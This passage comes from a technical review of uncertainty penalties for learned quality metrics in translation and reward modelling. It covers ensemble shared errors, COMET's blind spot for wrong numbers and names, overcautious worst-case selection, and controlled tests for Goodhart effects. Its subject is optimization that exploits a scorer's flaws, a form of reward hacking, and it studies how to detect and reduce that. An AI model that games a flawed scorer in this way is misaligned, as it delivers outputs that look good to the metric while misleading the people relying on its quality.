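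Their explanation is that ensembles disagree about borderline cases but can extrapolate in the same wrong direction on text far from their training data. They suggest that Monte Carlo dropout may have the same weakness, which would fit its falling variance on the TED talks. However, they tracked lists and length only for the mean reward. The ensemble members may have agreed that a list is better but disagreed about how much better. If so, a penalty could have caught some of the excess.

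### More copies do not remove a shared error

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as an ensemble grows. They consider ideal training with a drift penalty of strength β, which gives each answer a new probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/β)

As the number of ensemble members *n* increases, the model trained on their average score approaches the model that would result from training on their expected score, and the difference shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n. In the limit, this is as good as training on true quality if the members' errors average out to zero, but any error they share remains no matter how many members are added.

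Suppose all answers are equally good, but every ensemble member overrates a rare 1% of them by 0.5. Training raises their share to 2.7% with β = 0.5 and to 60% with β = 0.1, whether the ensemble has five members or 500. An uncertainty penalty lowers this share only to the extent that the members disagree more on the overrated answers than on the others. If σ̂ is 0.05 higher on the overrated answers and λ is 1, their share with β = 0.1 is still 48%.

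An error shared by all ensemble members looks like success in the logs, because μ̂ rises while σ̂ stays flat. This resembles the case in which every rule chose the candidate on which all five members agreed. The error shows up as a change in the outputs, so a developer can compare simple properties such as length, formatting and copied words with their range in the rated data. If the share of outputs containing lists rises from 8% to 50%, that is a warning even if every scorer rates the outputs highly.

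The best remedy is a scorer that makes different mistakes. Few developers can pretrain an encoder five times, so combining existing metrics is more practical. COMET uses the encoder XLM-R and MetricX uses mT5, so an ensemble of the two combines models with different pretraining and needs no further training. The developer first has to put their scores on a common scale, for instance by standardizing each metric's scores over the candidates for each source. The two metrics can still share errors, because both learned from WMT ratings.

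### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, exposed COMET's blind spot for wrong numbers and names by using it to select translations. They sampled 100 translations of each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English, and selected one by MBR decoding with various metrics. For a German sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, the translation selected with COMET gave the year as 1980. In another example, President Tebboune became "Tebboene". In several cases, MBR decoding with COMET selected a translation with such an error even though most of the samples had the right number or name.

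They then counted mismatched numbers automatically and checked the mismatches by hand. The table also gives an F1 score for how well the numbers in the translations match those in the source.

| Translation chosen by | Genuine number errors | F1, German–English | F1, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no metric | – | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 | 93.4 |
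| MBR with COMET trained on direct assessments | 7.2% | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| MBR with COMET trained on MQM | 16.6% | 82.4 | 77.1 |

BLEU and chrF++ only compare words and characters, yet both led to fewer errors in numbers than COMET. The version of COMET trained on the more careful MQM ratings did worst. Beam search, which looks for the system's most probable translation, rarely makes these errors, so a developer who tested COMET only on beam search output could easily miss the problem.

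In the 2021 WMT evaluation, COMET usually scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. But candidates in a real pool differ in many ways at once, so one with the wrong year can win if it reads slightly better and COMET deducts too little for the year. COMET averages over all the tokens in a sentence, which may be part of why one wrong digit has so little effect.

Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with synthetic examples of number and name errors. In German to English, this raised the number score from 90.3 to 92.7. In English to German, the score for people's names rose from 54.2 to 60.5, compared with 70.0 for beam search. Name scores are low for every method because automatic name recognition is unreliable, and even a second human translation scored only 77.7. Translations selected with the retrained metric still had more errors than ordinary beam search output.

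Newer metrics also have blind spots. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested COMET-22, XCOMET, MetricX-24 and GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model to act as a judge. They took machine translations and introduced one error at a time, such as changing "duke" to "king", "he" to "I", or the present tense to the past. Checking by hand left 1,031 pairs that differed by a single error. Every metric could distinguish a translation from a version with its words shuffled, but each failed to detect some kinds of single error. MetricX-24 did best overall. Classical Chinese is very different from the news text that most metrics were trained on, so these results may overstate the problem for modern languages.

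COMET scores can also miss errors in ordinary translation. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) compares three approaches in a shared task on translating names. Their COMET scores were similar, although Google's Gemini translated names more accurately than the others. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) counted how many people a translated passage seems to mention when the original mentions only one. Systems with high scores from a quality-estimation version of COMET still often made one person seem like two, for example by switching between masculine and feminine nouns.

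### Whether uncertainty flags these errors

No published experiment seems to have measured σ̂ on translations with a wrong number or name. An ensemble or dropout estimate will probably miss many of these errors. If COMET's internal representation hardly changes when 1970 becomes 1980, the scores computed from it and their spread will hardly change either. Direct prediction has a better chance of catching such errors in principle, because it learns from translations that raters marked down and the metric did not. But its second model is also a COMET model, and it can learn to predict these errors only if it can detect the wrong number or name.

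A developer can test this without any human ratings:

1. Take several hundred correct translations that contain a number or a name.
2. Change that item in each one and leave everything else as it is.
3. Score both versions and record the changes in μ̂ and σ̂.
4. Compare the total drop in μ̂ − λσ̂ with the usual gap between the top candidates.

Suppose the change lowers μ̂ by 0.01 and raises σ̂ by 0.005. With λ = 1, the conservative score drops by 0.015. If the best two candidates for a source typically differ by 0.03, the candidate with the wrong number will often still be selected. Quinjica and colleagues also built 334 pairs with harmless changes, such as a name formatted differently. These pairs are useful as the second half of the test because σ̂ should not rise on them.

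For numbers, a direct check is probably better than any uncertainty estimate. The regular expressions that Amrhein and Sennrich used wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers, such as when "3 pm" became "15:00" or "15" became "fifteen". With a genuine error rate of 7.2%, roughly three in ten flags would be false alarms. That is too many to reject candidates automatically, but the check could lower a candidate's score a little or decide between two close candidates.

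### Choosing generic outputs

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, show the effects that too much caution can have. In one of their tasks, mathematics tutoring, a language model wrote 32 possible replies to a student who had made a mistake. A classifier estimated which teaching strategy suited the situation, and a language model judge scored each reply for quality and fit with each strategy.

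One experiment compared two ways of choosing a reply. The first picks the reply with the highest expected score, weighting each strategy by its probability. The second uses conformal prediction with 95% target coverage to select a set of plausible strategies, then picks the reply with the best worst-case score in that set. A separate reward model then evaluated the results.

| Choice | Reward | Wins against a random reply | Wins against the human teacher |
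|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | 0.858 | – | 71.6% |
| Highest expected score | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Best worst case | 0.809 | 39.3% | 62.2% |

The cautious rule did worse than choosing at random. Daheim and Gurevych traced this to two poor strategies, giving a generic answer and telling the student the solution, which were each in the plausible set more than half the time. An invented example shows how this happens:

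| Reply | Score if a guiding question is right (70%) | If a generic answer is right (20%) | If telling is right (10%) | Expected | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific hint | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| General encouragement | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |

The hint is much better on average, but it fits badly with telling the solution, and the worst-case rule judges the hint only by that possibility, which has a 10% probability. The problem was severe because the classifier was right only 47.3% of the time, so the plausible set contained 77% of all strategies on average.

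Results were mixed on the other task, writing peer reviews. With the model Qwen3 on one dataset, the worst-case rule produced the most verifiable reviews (2.89 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 2.77 for random choice) but also the least actionable (1.35 against 1.48). When Daheim and Gurevych increased the number of candidates from 16 to 192 with another model, the expected-score rule kept improving but the worst-case rule got worse. If a score is a poor target, whether raw or cautious, selecting from more candidates can do more harm.

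In these experiments, the uncertainty was about the right strategy or review score, not the judge's error. A lower confidence bound with a moderate λ is also much less extreme than a worst case, whose closest equivalent for metrics is taking the lowest score in a large ensemble.

### Free but correct translations

Translation metrics could produce a similar effect. Most of their training ratings are of machine translations, which tend to stay close to the source. A free translation is therefore less like the training data, and its scores may vary more across ensemble members or dropout runs. A trained error predictor may also predict larger errors when a translation is worded very differently from the reference. Those predictions would be correct, but the metric's typical error in such cases may be to *underrate* a good translation.

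Suppose a free translation has a true quality of 0.90 and a literal one 0.82:

| Translation | True quality | μ̂ | σ̂ | μ̂ − 0.5σ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Literal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The metric already underrates the free translation, and the penalty lowers its score further, so any λ above 0.33 selects the worse translation. Penalties of this kind can strongly favor typical outputs, as the penalty on unfamiliar answers did on hard reasoning tasks. Favoring typical answers helped on those tasks, but in literary translation the typical wording may just be more literal.

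Two signs of too much caution are that σ̂ falls while μ̂ stays flat, and that the selected translations become more similar to one another or to the output of greedy decoding. A more direct check uses human translations. The German–English data that Amrhein and Sennrich used has two for every source, so a developer can score one with the other as the reference and compare its σ̂ with that of machine translations of similar rated quality. If the human translations have a clearly higher σ̂, the penalty favours machine-like wording.

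A smaller λ is the simplest remedy. A developer can also apply the penalty only among candidates whose μ̂ is within a small margin of the best, as DARC's near-tie rule does with its own scores. This limits how much estimated quality the system can give up for certainty. In the example, a margin of 0.01 would keep the free translation.

### When the worst case gives no answer

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) shows theoretically that pessimism can solve one selection problem completely and fail on a very similar one. The paper assumes that every answer is either good or bad and that the pool contains at least one good answer. The training data shows which answers were good for earlier prompts. The pessimistic rule accepts an answer only if it is good under every way of judging answers that fits both the training data and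 the assumption about the pool.

In the example where pessimism succeeds, the possible answers have a fixed order, and each prompt has a hidden cut-off. Answers up to the cut-off are good and later ones are bad. Suppose the pool for a new prompt contains answers 2 and 3. Since at least one of them is good, the cut-off must be 2 or higher. Answer 2 is then certainly good, while answer 3 is bad if the cut-off is exactly 2. The pessimistic rule accepts only answer 2, which is always a correct choice. A yes-or-no scorer trained in advance can't match this, because the cut-offs of earlier prompts carry no information about the new one. (Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a scorer with finer grades could.)

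The penalized rule fails in an example where every prompt has two possible answers, A and B. For all prompts except one, A is certainly good and B may be good or bad. For the exceptional prompt, B is certainly good and A may be good or bad. Unless training has revealed which prompt is exceptional, any new prompt could be the one, so A might be bad. B might also be bad, because the prompt could be ordinary. The rule therefore rejects both answers, even though at least one of them is good.

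Yet the problem is easy, since always choosing A is wrong on at most one prompt. The pessimistic rule fails because it gives a single remote possibility as much weight as all the others together. A lower confidence bound based on sensible probabilities would avoid this, because A would have a mean near 1 and a tiny σ̂. The example is therefore evidence against worst-case rules more than against moderate penalties, though a very large λ brings the bound closer to the worst case.

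Hanneke and colleagues replace pessimism with a tournament. A model learns from pairs of answers which one is better, compares every pair in the pool, and selects the answer with the most wins. Suppose the pool has some good answers and B bad ones, and the model gets every comparison between a good and a bad answer right. Each good answer then wins at least B times. A bad answer can beat only the other bad ones, so it wins at most B − 1 times, and the answer with the most wins must be good.

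Comparing every pair in a pool of 100 candidates takes 4,950 comparisons, and any of them can be wrong. The number of training examples needed for the method's guarantee grows roughly with the square of the pool size. A developer who uses the lowest ensemble score can tell that the penalty has failed when all the candidates' conservative scores bunch together near the bottom of the scale. The developer can then choose among the candidates using direct comparisons, the ensemble mean or a human translator.

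### How automatic scores misled

Anyone who tests a penalty has to choose a judge, and the metric-bias study shows how easily that choice can decide the result. In the experiment of Kovacs and colleagues, four kinds of judge gave different accounts of the same comparison between translations selected with a single metric and greedy decoding:

| Judge | Verdict on single-metric selection |
|---|---|
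| The metric used for selection | Large improvement |
| Other neural metrics | Improvement |
| BLEU | Large decline |
| Human MQM ratings | No improvement, and in some cases significantly worse |

Checking the result with a second neural metric, as is common, would have confirmed a gain that didn't exist. This is probably because the metrics were trained on similar ratings with similar encoders, so they overrate some of the same translations. Human raters did find an improvement when an ensemble of *different* metrics selected the translations. That ensemble used no uncertainty penalty, so it is an important baseline.

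Eisenstein and colleagues saw the same thing with reward models. Their T5-XXL judge had learned from the same preferences as the models it was judging. When they instead prompted PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen that data, they found more overoptimization after reinforcement learning. A useful automatic judge therefore needs different training data. For translation, a prompted language model such as GEMBA is a better candidate than another metric trained on WMT ratings, although it also has blind spots.

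### A test with controls

A test of the penalty needs enough optimization to cause a Goodhart effect, and it needs controls that separate the effect of σ̂ from other changes. For selection among translations, it could run as follows:

1. Set λ on separate sources, then leave it fixed.
2. Generate 256 candidates for each of 300 new sources. Use random subsets of 4, 16 and 64 as well as the full pool, so that the pressure increases in steps.
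3. At each step, select one translation with a single metric, with the ensemble mean, with the penalized score and with a shuffled penalty. Add greedy decoding as a fixed point of comparison.
4. Score all the selected translations with an automatic judge that has different training data.
5. Have annotators mark MQM errors in the translations selected at N = 16 and N = 256, and in the greedy ones, without knowing which rule chose them.

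Step 5 requires at most 2,700 ratings, and fewer when several rules choose the same translation. For the single metric, it is best to rotate through the ensemble members from source to source, so that the result doesn't depend on one member that happens to be unusually good or bad.

The shuffled penalty uses the same σ̂ values but randomly reassigns them among the candidates for the same source. This control is needed because any change to the scores makes the system select less strictly by the metric, and under a Goodhart effect, less strict selection can improve quality by itself. In the earlier GRPO example with four translations, a σ̂ of 0.13 made the highest-scoring translation lose to the second. After shuffling, that value falls on the highest-scoring translation only a quarter of the time, and otherwise that translation wins. If the real penalty improves human ratings more than the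 shuffled one, the extra improvement comes from which candidates have high σ̂.

A full shuffle can make the control too weak. If low-scoring candidates usually have a high σ̂, it assigns some of those large values to high-scoring candidates. Sorting the candidates by μ̂ and shuffling σ̂ only among neighbours, for example in groups of eight, mostly preserves the relation between the two. Repeating the shuffle several times and averaging the results is also worthwhile, at least for the automatic judge.

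Another control penalizes each candidate by how improbable it is under the translation system, with the penalty rescaled to the same spread as σ̂. If this works just as well, the uncertainty estimate may only be favouring typical translations.

In reinforcement learning, the steps are separate training runs with weaker and weaker drift penalties. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each run roughly to convergence instead of comparing checkpoints from a single run, because a checkpoint may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its distance from the starting model. The shuffled control swaps σ̂ values within each group of sampled translations before computing the advantages. Each rule needs at least two or three random seeds, so this version takes far more compute.

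### Reading the results

The table assumes that human ratings decide the outcome.

| Result as the pressure increases | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule keeps improving | The pressure is too low to cause a Goodhart effect | Test larger pools or reinforcement learning |
| The mean and the penalized score do equally well, and both beat the single metric | Averaging brings the benefit | Drop the penalty |
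| The penalized score beats both the mean and the shuffled penalty | σ̂ identifies overrated translations | Keep the penalty |
| The real and shuffled penalties do equally well, and both beat the mean | Less strict selection brings the benefit | Use fewer candidates or a stronger drift penalty |
| The penalized score does worse than the mean, and its translations are more literal | The penalty removes good but unusual translations | Lower λ or apply it only to near-ties |
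| Every rule gets worse while the winners' σ̂ stays flat | The ensemble members share an error | Add a different metric or a direct check |
| The automatic judge reports a gain that people do not find | The judge shares the metric's bias | Replace the judge |

The comparison should also use each rule's best N, chosen on other sources, because the ensemble mean at N = 16 may do as well as the penalized score at N = 256 with a sixteenth of the generation compute.

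An average can also hide a change in the kinds of errors. MQM annotators record the type and severity of each error, so evaluators can count errors by type and severity without collecting more ratings. A penalty might halve the number of invented phrases while wrong numbers become more common, and the average rating could still improve. That might be a good trade when translating a novel, but it would be a reason to reject the system for translating the dosage instructions on a medicine.
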